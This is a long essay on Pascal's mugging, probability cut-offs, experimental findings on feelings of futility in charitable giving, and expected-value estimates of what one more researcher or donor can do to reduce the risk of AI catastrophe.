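A stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension if you hand over a little money. You are almost sure he is lying, but if you think there is a one in a quadrillion chance that he isn't, his offer is worth 1,000 happy days in expectation, surely more than the money is worth. If you think the chance is smaller, he can promise more days. This version of Pascal's mugging comes from Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022). Nick Bostrom published the case in 2009, and its name alludes to Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven makes belief in God a good bet. People now use the term for any situation in which a tiny chance of a vast benefit seems to make it rational to accept a sacrifice that will almost certainly achieve nothing.

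Some people worry that working to prevent AI catastrophe is like paying Pascal's mugger. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that a high probability of catastrophe, or "p(doom)", does not rule this out, though it is commonly offered as reassurance.

In Thornley's story, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley says he will make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is one chance in a bajillion (some absurdly large number) that this is true. The stranger reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. When you say that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be one, because the probability of hell is 50 percent.

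That answer is unpersuasive. Handing over your wallet changes the outcome only if the stranger is telling the truth and the coin would otherwise have landed tails, which has one chance in two bajillion. The high risk of hell does almost nothing to make that chance large enough to matter. Thornley concludes that an act resembles paying the mugger if you are extremely unlikely to make a difference, however likely the disaster is. Thornley doesn't think AI safety work is a mugging, since most readers are only about four introductions away from a president or the head of an AI company, and their chances of making a difference are far better than one in a bajillion.

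One commenter replied, fairly, that people who cite a high p(doom) are usually discussing what a government should do, not what one person should do. A government can probably reduce a high risk, but it doesn't follow that one person can. Another commenter would hand over the wallet, because anyone in such a bizarre situation can no longer trust their sense of what is likely. But the story doesn't depend on being bizarre, since the same commenter accepted that it works as well with an asteroid that has an even chance of hitting the Earth.

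### Where to put the cut-off

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Otherwise, Monton says, in some situations we will very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason. Nicholas Smith defends a milder rule, which allows but doesn't require people to ignore tiny chances, as Kaczmarek explains in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*.

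The proposed cut-offs differ enormously. In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen lists three:

| Proposed by | Ignore chances below |
|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion |

Buffon's cut-off for ignoring a chance was the probability that a 56-year-old man will die on a given day, which sensible people ignore. Monton thinks people may choose their own cut-offs, within reason. A Pennsylvania voter with a one in 3.4 million chance of deciding the 2024 election would have had to ignore that chance under Buffon's or Condorcet's cut-off, but not under Monton's own.

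The higher cut-offs also rule out many ordinary precautions. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that people routinely take precautions or buy insurance against one-in-a-million risks. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) finds it hard to construct a view that dismisses mainstream work on the long-term future without also dismissing seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

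A reader of Kosonen's interview gives a different reason for having a cut-off, which is that people are bad at estimating tiny probabilities. As a child, this reader believed that accidentally breaking an atom would cause a nuclear explosion, and might have tried hard not to move if the chance had seemed worth worrying about. People's poor estimates are a good reason to distrust a made-up probability, but a much weaker reason to ignore one based on accident records or election polls.

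A cut-off rule must also specify what it applies to. Pruss (2022) imagines a game that picks a whole number at random from −1 to some very large N and pays you that many dollars. The game is obviously worth playing. But if N is a million, every result has less than one chance in a million, so a rule that ignores results that unlikely would ignore all of them and give you no reason to play. Tail discounting avoids this by ordering the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only a small amount of probability at each end.

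This repair does not help the futility argument. In Thornley's story, heaven and hell each have a probability of about 50 percent, so most of the probability of each lies outside the slices. Handing over your wallet moves a tiny amount of probability from hell to heaven, and that shift counts under the rule. A high p(doom) does matter under this kind of rule, but with ten bajillion people at stake, the rule also implies that you should pay the stranger.

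To refuse him, you need a rule that ignores the possibility that your own act makes the difference. Kosonen shows that such rules can send you round in a circle. Suppose that the cut-off is 2 percent, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5 percent, and that a donor can choose between:

- a malaria charity, which saves two lives;
- an AI safety project, which cuts the risk to 3 percent;
- a mixed project, which cuts the risk to 4 percent and saves one life.

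Suppose a donor can fund an AI project that reduces a risk by two percentage points, a malaria charity that saves two lives, or a mixed project that reduces the risk by one point and saves one life. If the donor ignores differences in risk of one point but not two, the AI project ranks above the malaria charity, the malaria charity above the mixed project, and the mixed project above the AI project. Whichever option the donor picks, another ranks above it. Comparing each option with doing nothing avoids this cycle, but Kosonen shows that the donor can then prefer an option that never turns out better than its rival and sometimes turns out worse.

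Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who exclude small risks stop caring how small those risks are or how bad the outcome would be. If both risks were below the cut-off, Parfit's engineer would have no reason to prefer a risk of killing ten people to a risk of killing a million.

Kaczmarek suggests that we may ignore outlandish possibilities but not ones that are merely improbable. In one of Kaczmarek's cases, a man offers to save a quadrillion people in another dimension with a magic spell in exchange for your pocket change. In the other, a warlord offers, for the same price, to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days' time. Even if the two offers have the same expected value, Kaczmarek would refuse the magician's and accept the warlord's. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely, but it fits our understanding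 of the world, whereas the spell could work only if theories we barely believe were true. Martin Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, similarly uses a notion other than probability to determine which risks we may ignore.

I find no better way to explain

 why the mugger is so easy to dismiss, and the proposal leaves votes and reactors alone. It also does little for the futility argument. Casting a deciding vote, or persuading the official who stops a dangerous project, would be a remarkable event, but nobody would have to change their picture of how the world works.

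### When everyone ignores the same small chance

Kosonen imagines an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Many people control defence systems, each with a tiny chance of success, and using one costs a little. Anyone who ignores tiny chances sees only the cost and does nothing. If a million people each have an independent one-in-a-million chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is

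1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 percent

With five million people it is over 99 percent. If they all treat their own chance as zero, the asteroid hits.

A commenter on Thornley's post uses God's coin to make the same objection. Suppose you could take a huge number of costly actions that together were certain to send everyone to heaven. If you refused each one because its chance of mattering was tiny, everyone would risk hell for no good reason.

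With the mugger's offer, many small chances don't add up to a large one. Either he has magical powers or he hasn't, so a million people who pay him are no more likely to get their happy days than one person is. Real efforts usually fall somewhere between the asteroid and the mugger. A thousand researchers are more likely to have one success among them if they try different ideas, because if they all rely on the same mistaken idea, they will all fail.

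A defender of cut-offs can apply the rule to the group, so that nobody may ignore a small chance if everyone's chances together are large. Kosonen points out that the defender then has to say who belongs to the group. Your reason to use your asteroid defence system would also depend on whether strangers had systems of their own, even if your chance of success was the same either way. Neither version of the rule helps the futility argument much, because the group version doesn't excuse people whose small chances add up, and the individual version lets everyone ignore their small chance of stopping the asteroid, even if it then hits.

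### What each alternative costs

Giving every chance its full weight can also lead to bad outcomes. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) imagine that God gives you, on your deathbed, a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9 percent chance of giving you ten years. You accept, and he keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die shortly afterwards.

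Every swap looked like a good deal, yet you have exchanged a certain year of life for almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas show that there are only three ways to respond:

| Response | What you have to accept |
|---|---|
| Recklessness | Giving up a certain good for a minute chance of a vast one was right. |
| Timidity | At some point you should refuse a slightly smaller chance of a prize, however much larger the prize becomes. |
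| Non-transitivity | Each ticket can be better than the one before it without the last being better than the first. |

A cut-off is a form of timidity, and it protects you less than you might expect. If you otherwise choose by expected years of life, you stop only at the 9,206th swap under Buffon's rule, when your chance of survival is about one in 10,000, and at the 35,215th under Monton's. To keep even a 50 percent chance of survival, you would need a cut-off of 50 percent, which no one could follow in practice.

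Beckstead and Thomas argue that timid views in general require extreme aversion to risk and can make the best choice depend on events in remote parts of space and time that you can't affect. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, makes the same objection using events in ancient Egypt, and concludes that avoiding recklessness brings severe problems. But recklessness is also hard to accept, because it ranks any chance of an infinite reward, however tiny, above any finite reward that is certain. Even if some chances are small enough to ignore, the futility argument works only if the cut-off is high enough to exclude the chance that a particular person actually has of making a difference.

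### Wanting to be the one who helps

Many people turn down long shots without having a minimum probability in mind, because they dislike the thought that their sacrifice will probably achieve nothing. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes Evie, who has $1,000 to give away. She believes that reducing the risk of human extinction does the most good in expectation, but her gift has perhaps one chance in a trillion trillion of preventing extinction. She is tempted to give to a global health charity instead, and would probably call this risk aversion.

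If she is averse to the risk of the world turning out terribly, that may even strengthen the case for preventing extinction. Her preference makes sense as risk aversion only if she wants to avoid making no difference herself.

Greaves and colleagues show how this can conflict with wanting the best outcome. Rio and Renzo each choose between two ways of saving lives. The safe option saves two lives for certain but does some harm, which we can count as losing half a life, so it is worth 1.5 lives. The risky option has an equal chance of saving four lives or none, so it is worth two lives on average. The two risky options are linked, so if both people choose them, one saves four lives and the other saves none.

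Suppose that each of them values the difference they personally make at its square root, a standard way to represent risk aversion. The safe option scores √1.5, or about 1.22, and the risky one scores ½ × √4 = 1. Both therefore choose the safe option.

| Choice | Rio's difference | Renzo's difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose safe | 1.5 lives | 1.5 lives | 3 lives |
| Both choose risky | 4 or 0 lives | 0 or 4 lives | 4 lives for certain |

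As a group they would certainly have done better by taking the risk, and each can work this out. Their only reason for refusing it is concern about their own records.

The perfect link between the two risks is artificial, but the conclusion holds for large groups without it. If a thousand people choose the risky option and their risks are independent, they will save about 2,000 lives, and almost certainly more than 1,900. If they all choose the safe option, they will achieve the equivalent of saving 1,500.

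None of this contradicts Thornley. Your chance of making a difference matters because it helps determine how much better you can expect the world to be if you act. Rio and Renzo go wrong by treating the possibility that their own effort will achieve nothing as an additional reason not to act, although the people in danger don't care which of them succeeds.

Greaves and colleagues suspect that such preferences often come from a desire for a meaningful life. If your donation saves children from malaria, you have done something significant, whereas if you give to prevent extinction and it changes nothing, your sacrifice was in one sense for nothing. They don't claim that it is always wrong to care about this, but they doubt that it makes sense for someone who hoped to find meaning in benevolence, since it can lead that person to help others less. If Renzo chose the safe option because he wanted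 to be sure of having saved someone, he didn't choose it for the sake of the people who needed saving.

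## What the feeling of futility responds to in experiments

The feeling of futility is a reasonable guide if it follows the marginal difference an act makes. Someone who loses heart on learning that a problem is enormous may have noticed that their help would do less there.

Experimenters can test whether the feeling of futility responds to the good that help does by keeping its benefit the same and changing the size of the problem, as in the clinic example. If people value the same help less when the problem is larger, they are responding to something other than the good it does. That would count against the rational defence of the feeling, unless they had a reason, such as a risk of reinfection, to think the help would achieve less.

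### The same lives in a larger camp

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked 54 students to imagine being officials of a small developing country. Two of the programmes they could fund would bring clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera. Each would save 4,500 lives, one in a camp of 250,000 people and the other in a camp of 11,000. The students compared each water programme with a road programme and a jobs programme that cost about the same, rather than with each other. They used a scale from −6 to +6, with positive scores favouring the water programme. The programme for the small camp averaged 0.45 and the one for the large camp averaged −0.20.

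Most of the students understood that both water programmes would save the same number of people. But when the researchers asked directly, 44 percent said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 42 percent had no preference, and 14 percent chose the larger one.

In a second experiment, 162 students decided whether to send a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 sick people alive each day. They would send it to a small camp 93 percent of the time and to a large camp less often, but still 59 percent of the time.

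Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues considered whether worry about reinfection explained the students' lower ratings of the plane for large camps. In one large camp, the plane would raise the share of patients with clean water from 5 to 7 percent, leaving tens of thousands of others to spread the disease. In another, it would raise the share from 93 to 95 percent. Anyone worried about reinfection should have thought the plane much less useful in the first camp, but the students lowered their ratings for both by about the same amount. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the lower ratings either. The researchers left out the 17 percent of students who thought the plane would save more lives in a small camp, and kept the 23 percent who thought it would save more in a large one.

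A third experiment asked 165 students how many lives a new treatment would have to save in a year to deserve $10 million from a charitable foundation. About two-thirds required it to save more lives when the disease killed more people. The table gives their median answers, along with the number of lives the researchers later said each treatment would save.

| Disease | Deaths last year | Lives the treatment had to save | Lives it would save |
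|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| B | 160,000 | 60,000 | 15,000 |
| C | 290,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |

Someone who stuck to these answers would fund only the treatment for disease A, which saves the fewest people. It would be fair to criticize a treatment for a common disease for saving only 20,000 out of 290,000 people, but that is no reason to let 20,000 people die in order to save 10,000.

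When the students saw all three treatments side by side, with the number of lives each would save, most ranked them by that number, and only 16 percent ranked them by the proportion of patients saved. It seems hard to judge whether 4,500 lives is a lot without something to compare it with, whereas everyone knows that 98 percent is nearly everything. *Pseudoinefficacy* (Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga, 2015) describes an experiment in which people supported an airport safety measure more strongly if it would save 98 percent of 150 lives than if it would save 150 lives. Even saving 85 percent of 150 lives got more support than saving 150.

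The participants were students making hypothetical decisions, but their judgments followed the proportion of a problem that an act would solve, even when that meant preferring to save fewer people. A sense of futility that works the same way will grow with the size of the problem, even if the act does just as much good.

### One child among millions

Researchers have also studied real gifts, with less consistent results. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each for completing an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters had a picture and short description of a hungry little girl, and others had statistics about hunger in Africa. People gave $2.83 on average after reading about the girl and $1.17 after reading the statistics, although the money went to the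 same charity either way.

Other participants first read a short lesson explaining that specific people move us more than statistics do. They gave $1.36 after reading about the girl and $1.26 after reading the statistics. The lesson led people to give similar amounts in response to the two appeals, but only because they gave less to the girl.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the problem's size, because the letters differed in many other ways. A later experiment in the same series comes closer, since some people saw the statistics alongside the child's story. According to Västfjäll and colleagues, donations fell dramatically when donors learned that the child was one of millions who needed food. If that is right, seeing the statistics discouraged people from giving help that would have done the child just as much good.

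Later studies cast doubt on the result. In *The elusive power of the individual victim*, Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) showed 924 Americans an appeal about one poor mother, five mothers, millions of mothers, or one mother together with figures about millions, and asked how much of a possible $50 prize they would donate. Neither the amounts nor people's feelings differed significantly between the four versions. A second experiment, with 1,085 people, adapted the appeal from Small and colleagues and used the same wording for one girl and for girls across Kenya. The number of people in need made no significant difference.

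Hart and colleagues point out that the original appeal for the girl included a picture, a story and an explanation of how the money would help her, while the statistical appeal had none of these. They also caution that theirs was not a direct replication, and that people were promising money they might never win. Their samples may also have been too small to detect an effect as weak as the one a recent meta-analysis estimated. But in 2024 Maier and colleagues published a replication of Small and colleagues that found no sign that people favour an identifiable victim. Their best estimate was that identifiability explained none of the variation in their results, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 0.3 percent.

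There is good evidence that people judge the same help to be less valuable when the problem is larger, but only weak evidence that statistics about millions make them give less to one child. In some studies, a larger problem increased support for political action. Hart had previously found that people who read about many polar bears threatened by climate change supported climate policies more than people who read about one, but were no more willing to change their own habits. The same pattern did not appear in the experiments with mothers and girls.

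Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, replicated an earlier finding that donors prefer charities whose past costs were low. This is another departure from judging by marginal difference, because past costs are relevant to a new donor only if they help predict what the next gift will do.

### Children out of reach

Västfjäll and colleagues introduced the term pseudoinefficacy for the loss of motivation people feel when they can effectively help some but know of others they can't help. For example, a person thinks "I can't save them all" and so gives nothing to the child they could save. They studied this with small numbers of children, so that nobody could dismiss the help as negligible.

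In the first experiment, 94 Swedish students had just earned 70 kronor. Some read about one child who would receive whatever they gave, and others read about two children, only one of whom would receive the money. The first group offered 26.5 kronor on average and the second 20.2. The second group also rated their gift as slightly less likely to make a real difference (2.1 instead of 2.4 on a five-point scale), but with so few participants, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. It is therefore unclear whether the second group believed their gift would achieve less or only felt worse about giving it.

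The later experiments mostly measured "warm glow", the good feeling that people expect to get from helping. In one, 543 Americans imagined giving food to a starving child while other children needed clean water and medicine. The instructions stated explicitly that they could help only the one child, so the others did not affect what the gift would achieve. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the warm glow at 54.9 with no other children, 50.8 with one, and 47.1 with six.

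Two further experiments looked for the cause. Replacing the six other children with six plain shapes had no significant effect on the warm glow. Replacing them with unpleasant pictures unrelated to hunger, such as a shark, lowered it about as much as the children did. Such pictures don't make a gift of food less useful, so if the result is reliable, part of what feels like futility is just a bad mood caused by something nearby. But only 104 students took part in the experiment with the unpleasant pictures, and the overall result was at the edge of statistical significance, so it needs repeating.

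Expected warm glow may also be a poor guide to what people do. A longer 2014 manuscript of the same work, *Whoever Saves One Life Saves the World*, contains two experiments on donations that are not in the published article. In the first, 662 students saw one child they could help and six they couldn't, and imagined having $25 to give. The researchers sorted them by whether they said that the six had put them off or had spurred them on:

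| How the six other children affected them | Number of students | Average gift |
|---|---|---|
| Put them off | 203 | $9.45 |
| Neither | 269 | $10.81 |
| Spurred them on | 190 | $14.24 |

The groups are based on what people said about themselves, and generous people may be more likely to say that suffering motivates them. But the table does show that knowing about people you can't help doesn't discourage everyone, since nearly as many students said it motivated them as said it discouraged them.

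In the second experiment, with 353 people, either nobody could help six of the children or other donors had already helped them. Discouraged people offered about $13 for the remaining child in the first case and more than $20 in the second, though the gift would have done that child the same good in both.

In *The Influence of Proportion Dominance and Global Need Perception on Donations*, Ein-Gar and Give'on (2022) asked 207 students to choose either four or eight charitable causes that mattered to them, and then to consider giving to a campaign for one of these causes. Students who had chosen four causes offered an average of 26.56 shekels out of a possible prize of 50, while those who had chosen eight offered 21.52. Choosing more causes makes each one seem a smaller part of what matters, although the campaign itself is no different.

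But the students who thought the world had more problems in need of donations tended to offer more. This is only a correlation, and caring people may both notice more problems and give more. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that awareness of great need generally makes helping feel pointless.

### Do people name a fair share?

Other experiments test whether people who offer the same amount however large the result is, as in the bird survey, are naming a reasonable donation rather than the value of the whole result.

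Baron and Greene (1996) tested this idea, among others, in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*. According to Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, they told people that the size of the benefit was fixed, and that it would go ahead if more than half of those asked were willing to pay at least their share of the cost. Nobody's payment could then make the benefit larger, so people who had thought of their payment as a donation should have started to consider the size of the whole benefit, but they considered it no more than before.

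In another of their experiments, people said how much they would pay for each death that a car safety device prevented. They offered about the same amount per death whether the device prevented one death or ten, which implies paying roughly ten times as much in total for the second device. Someone with a fixed donation of $100 in mind would have offered $100 per death for the first device and $10 per death for the second. When other people named a total instead, they raised it by far less than tenfold.

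A study of safety devices for people's own cars supports the same point. Participants would pay only about 20 percent more for a device that reduced their risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that reduced it by 4 in 100,000. They were buying the device for themselves, so there was no shared cost for them to pay a fair share of.

Baron and Greene conclude that their 11 experiments are generally inconsistent with the donation explanation. They think people mostly respond to how important a type of benefit seems, such as saving lives or protecting wildlife, and give too little weight to how much of it is offered.

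Guagnano, Dietz and Stern (1994), in *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, offer some support for the donation explanation. They found that a psychological model of altruism could explain what people said they would pay for a better environment, except when the payment was a tax. This suggests that people often answer such questions as donors rather than shoppers. This doesn't conflict with Baron and Greene's results, because someone can answer generously without working out how much good their own payment would do. The exception for taxes makes the bird survey harder to defend, because its respondents would have paid through higher prices, which are more like a tax than a gift.

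In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997), the economist Richard Carson questions whether people are really insensitive to size. He blames badly designed surveys for answers that barely change with size, and counts more than 30 tests of the issue that compared separate groups of people. In a well-known example, Toronto residents were supposedly willing to pay only slightly more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area. Carson checked the original graph and found that they would pay about 50 percent more.

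Carson also describes how a survey can mislead. Suppose one group is asked what they would pay to protect a habitat with five endangered species, and another is asked what they would pay to protect two of the five by saving the same habitat. The second group may reasonably assume that all five will survive, and offer the same amount. The bird survey may have had a similar problem, since the ponds were the same in every version.

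Part of this disagreement is about how sensitive to quantity people's answers should be. In one large survey that Baron cites, people would pay 57 percent more to preserve 57 wilderness areas than to preserve one. Carson argues that economic theory requires only that people pay more for more, and does not settle how much more. Baron regards such small increases as a sign that people are hardly thinking about quantity. Both could accept that a clearer question gets a more sensible answer, as Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found when they put the treatments side by side. None of this is evidence that people whose answers hardly change with quantity have calculated the difference their own payment would make.

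### Futility as an excuse

People may also conclude that their contribution is futile because they don't want to make it. Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1997), in *and besides, I probably couldn't have made a difference anyway*, studied this with social dilemmas, in which each member of a group does better by not cooperating but everyone does better if all of them cooperate. When cooperating required a larger personal sacrifice, people cooperated less and also came to think that cooperating would do less for the group.

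What you give up by acting does not in itself change how much the act helps others, so this belief was not responding to the marginal difference. Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland think people were justifying a choice they had made for other reasons. A second experiment ruled out another possible explanation they had identified.

Something similar may happen outside the laboratory. *How a Structural Solution to a Real World Social Dilemma Failed* (1996) reports that after a road gained a priority lane for people who shared cars, drivers who travelled alone regarded low travel costs, one of the main advantages of sharing, as less important than they had before. The researchers had predicted this as a form of self-justification. However, these drivers were playing down a benefit to themselves, not their effect on other people.

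A belief that you have a motive to hold may still be true. If the plane already has its sixty gifts, another is useless, even if the person who says so is short of money. But if an act feels futile, you can ask whether you would still think so if it took no money or effort. Someone who would happily sign a petition at their own front door but calls it pointless when they have to cross town is probably reacting to the journey.

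## What one more person or donor can expect to do about AI catastrophe

A gift that feeds some people in a famine does good even if the famine goes on, but AI catastrophe is nearly all or nothing. Smaller disasters could happen along the way, and many people might survive a loss of control, but nobody can prevent part of an extinction. If you work on the problem for years, the outcome will very probably be the same as it would have been without you.

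You can calculate your expected impact on AI catastrophe the same way you would calculate the expected impact of a vote. It is the amount by which you change the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the number of people at stake. If a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people and you lower its probability by one in a million, you save 8,000 lives in expectation.

The chance that one more person or donor will prevent an AI catastrophe is hard to estimate. Forecasters can use polls to estimate a voter's chance of deciding an election because they know what it takes to win. Nobody knows how much research or political pressure would prevent an AI catastrophe, or how close the world is to having enough, so any estimate has to be based on guesses.

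### A student's calculation

In April 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, who was choosing between AI safety research and starting a business to give away the profits, tried to do this. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, estimates what one more early-career researcher can expect to achieve. Counting only people now alive, the method comes down to multiplying five numbers:

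| Factor | Meaning | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | the chance of AI catastrophe, given what everyone else will do | 0.75% |
| Reduction per doubling | the fraction of that risk that would disappear if the field's total effort doubled | 5% |
| Doublings you add | log2(1 + your effort ÷ total effort) | log2(1 + 1.7 ÷ 15,000) = 0.000164 |
| Part not replaced | the fraction of your work that nobody would have done in your place | 30% |
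| People at stake | everyone alive | 8 billion |

The logarithm measures contributions in doublings. Someone who contributed as much as everyone else combined would add one doubling and cut the risk by 5 percent, from 0.75 percent to about 0.71 percent. The student adds about 1/8,800 of what everyone else contributes, or 0.000164 of a doubling.

The 1.7 is in researcher-years, adjusted for inexperience. Hazem would graduate in May 2029 and assumes that the career ends around 2033, when AI can do most human work, because by then the problem will have been solved or it will be too late. That leaves 3.6 working years. Hazem counts each of a new researcher's first two years as 0.3 of an average researcher's year and each of the next two as 0.7, which makes 2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.7 ≈ 1.7. The field's total is roughly 15,000 researcher-years.

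Multiplying everything together gives

0.0075 × 0.05 × 0.000164 × 0.3 × 8,000,000,000 ≈ 150 lives

The first four factors give a chance of about 1 in 54 million that this career prevents the catastrophe. An average American voter had about the same chance of deciding the 2008 election. A career takes far more effort than a vote, but 150 lives is a lot for 3.6 years of work. The best charities found by GiveWell, which evaluates charities by how much good they do per dollar, save a life for $3,000 to $5,500. At $4,000 each, saving 150 people would cost $600,000.

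Hazem's own answer is much larger because it includes future generations. If 3.3 billion people are born in each generation, and humanity has a 2 percent chance per generation of dying out from something other than AI, about 165 billion more people can be expected to be born. Hazem halves that, in case an AI catastrophe is not permanent, and adds the people alive today to reach about 90 billion. With the inputs above, this gives around 1,700 lives. Hazem concludes that a graduate would have to give GiveWell's charities an average of $5.1 million a year to do as much good, though that figure is about 50 percent higher than the rounded inputs imply.

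### Correcting the inputs

In May 2026 Hazem added a notice admitting two errors. The first was attributing the 0.75 percent to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, whose 2022 estimate was in fact 25 percent. Hazem doesn't know where the lower figure came from and probably didn't check it while using the AI model Claude to find sources. The second was citing a January 2026 forecast by Samotsvety of when such powerful AI would arrive. That forecast doesn't exist, and the group's real one dates from January 2023.

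Hazem did not revise the article, warned that other numbers in it are probably wrong, and now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The forecaster who reported the errors thought most of the other inputs looked reasonable.

If the baseline risk is 25 percent and everything else is unchanged, the career saves about 4,900 lives in expectation instead of 150. Hazem also cites a 2022 forecasting tournament and a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. In the tournament, superforecasters (people with an excellent record at predicting events) put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and experts put it at 3 percent. The median answer in the survey was 5 percent.

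| Source of the baseline risk | Baseline risk | Chance that this career prevents the catastrophe | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 1 in 107 million | 75 |
| Hazem's article, source unknown | 0.75% | 1 in 54 million | 150 |
| Experts in the tournament | 3% | 1 in 14 million | 590 |
| AI researchers | 5% | 1 in 8 million | 980 |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | 25% | 1 in 1.6 million | 4,900 |

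These estimates don't all describe the same event. If the catastrophe were a loss of control that half of humanity survived, the last column would be half as large. The chances are tiny, but far larger than those in Pascal's mugging.

The 5 percent reduction per doubling has even less support than the baseline risk. Hazem took it from a comment on an internet forum that suggested 5 to 10 percent, and acknowledges that nobody has measured it. The estimate would range from 45 lives saved, using the lowest risk in the table and a 3 percent reduction per doubling, to 9,800, using the highest risk and a 10 percent reduction.

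It is hard to see how anyone could measure the effect of one more person or donor on the risk of an AI catastrophe. Sempere (2026) points out in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* that a randomised trial would need several copies of the world, some with safety research and some without. Researchers could instead test whether people whom a training programme narrowly accepted went on to do better than those it narrowly rejected. That would show whether the programme produces good researchers, but not whether good researchers make a catastrophe less likely.

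Lack of evidence doesn't help the futility argument much, because someone who says that research achieves nothing is also guessing. If each doubling removes only half a percent of the risk, the career saves 15 lives on the 0.75 percent baseline and 490 on the 25 percent one. The expected benefit is negligible only if you are confident that the reduction is extremely close to zero. Someone might have grounds for that confidence, for instance if they think we will learn nothing about much more powerful AI systems from research on current ones, but the size of the problem isn't a reason for it.

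### The next worker and the average worker

Hazem found only one earlier attempt at this calculation, by Jordan Taylor in 2022, which gave higher figures because it counted a great many future people. Taylor guessed the chance that safety researchers would together avert a disaster and divided it by the number of researchers. A reader objected that this gives researchers' average effect, while someone choosing a career needs to know the effect of adding one more researcher, and Taylor added a correction.

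A rough estimate posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026 also divides by headcount. In the low version, 10,000 researchers work for 20 years and have a 1 percent chance of cutting the risk by 1 percent. In the middle version, 2,500 researchers work for five years and have a 50 percent chance of cutting the risk by 5 percent.

| Estimate | Expected lives saved per year of work |
|---|---|
| LessWrong, low version | 1 |
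| Hazem's inputs, living people only | 40 |
| The same with a 25% baseline risk | 1,400 |
| LessWrong, middle version | 25,000 |

The middle version of the LessWrong estimate is about 24,000 times the low one. A factor of 250 comes from the guess about what the whole field will achieve, and the rest from the number of researchers, the time they have and the years of life at stake. The estimate omits the baseline risk. It multiplies the 5 percent reduction by everyone's remaining years of life, which is correct only if the catastrophe is otherwise certain or if the 5 percent means five percentage points. If it means a 5 percent cut in a 25 percent risk, the estimate of 25,000 lives falls to about 6,000.

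Dividing by headcount also overstates what one more worker can do when returns diminish. About 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, according to a count that Hazem cites, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. Suppose that each doubling of the field, starting from a single worker, removes 5 percent of the original risk. Reaching 1,100 workers takes about ten doublings, which remove about 50 percent of the risk, or 0.046 percent per worker on average. The next worker adds only log2(1 + 1/1,100) = 0.0013 of a doubling and removes 0.0066 percent, about a seventh of the average.

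Early workers do the most valuable work, so going from 550 workers to 1,100 removes as much risk as going from 1,100 to 2,200, though the second step takes twice as many people. The averaging formula from the butcher's counter doesn't apply here because you know you are joining after the existing workers, not at a random point in the order.

An estimate also depends on how large the field is when you join. Technical safety research has been growing by about 21 percent a year. The count of 1,100 covers organisations known for safety work, and probably leaves out university researchers who do similar work under another name. If the total effort is really 30,000 researcher-years instead of 15,000, Hazem's career saves about 75 lives instead of 150. If AI systems end up doing much of the safety research, the total could be many times larger.

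Returns need not diminish smoothly. A project that needs six engineers may produce nothing with five, so the sixth makes far more difference than the average, like the sixtieth donor to the plane. People also differ a great deal in how much they achieve. In a study of Norwegian universities that Hazem cites, the more productive half of the researchers produced almost 85 percent of the output. Someone with no idea which half they will be in can reasonably use the average of everyone who joins to estimate their own contribution. After a year or two in the field, they may find that the average was much too high or too low for them.

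### When the work does harm

All of these calculations assume that more effort reduces the risk, but more effort could also increase it. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* mentions that safety research can speed up AI progress, either directly or by drawing in talent and money. Critics have said this about RLHF, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers and made them much more useful as products. Safety efforts also contributed, to varying degrees, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies now building the most powerful systems. The list's author nevertheless doesn't think that AI safety has done more harm than good so far.

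*When is AI safety research harmful?* describes a less obvious way that safety research can do harm. The people who decide whether to release an AI system bear only a small part of the loss if it destroys everyone, so they will accept more risk than is good for the world. Suppose a company will release a system only if the chance of catastrophe is below 5 percent, and the chance is currently 8 percent. If safety researchers halve that chance, the company will release the system, and the world will face a 4 percent chance of catastrophe that it would have avoided if the system had been held back.

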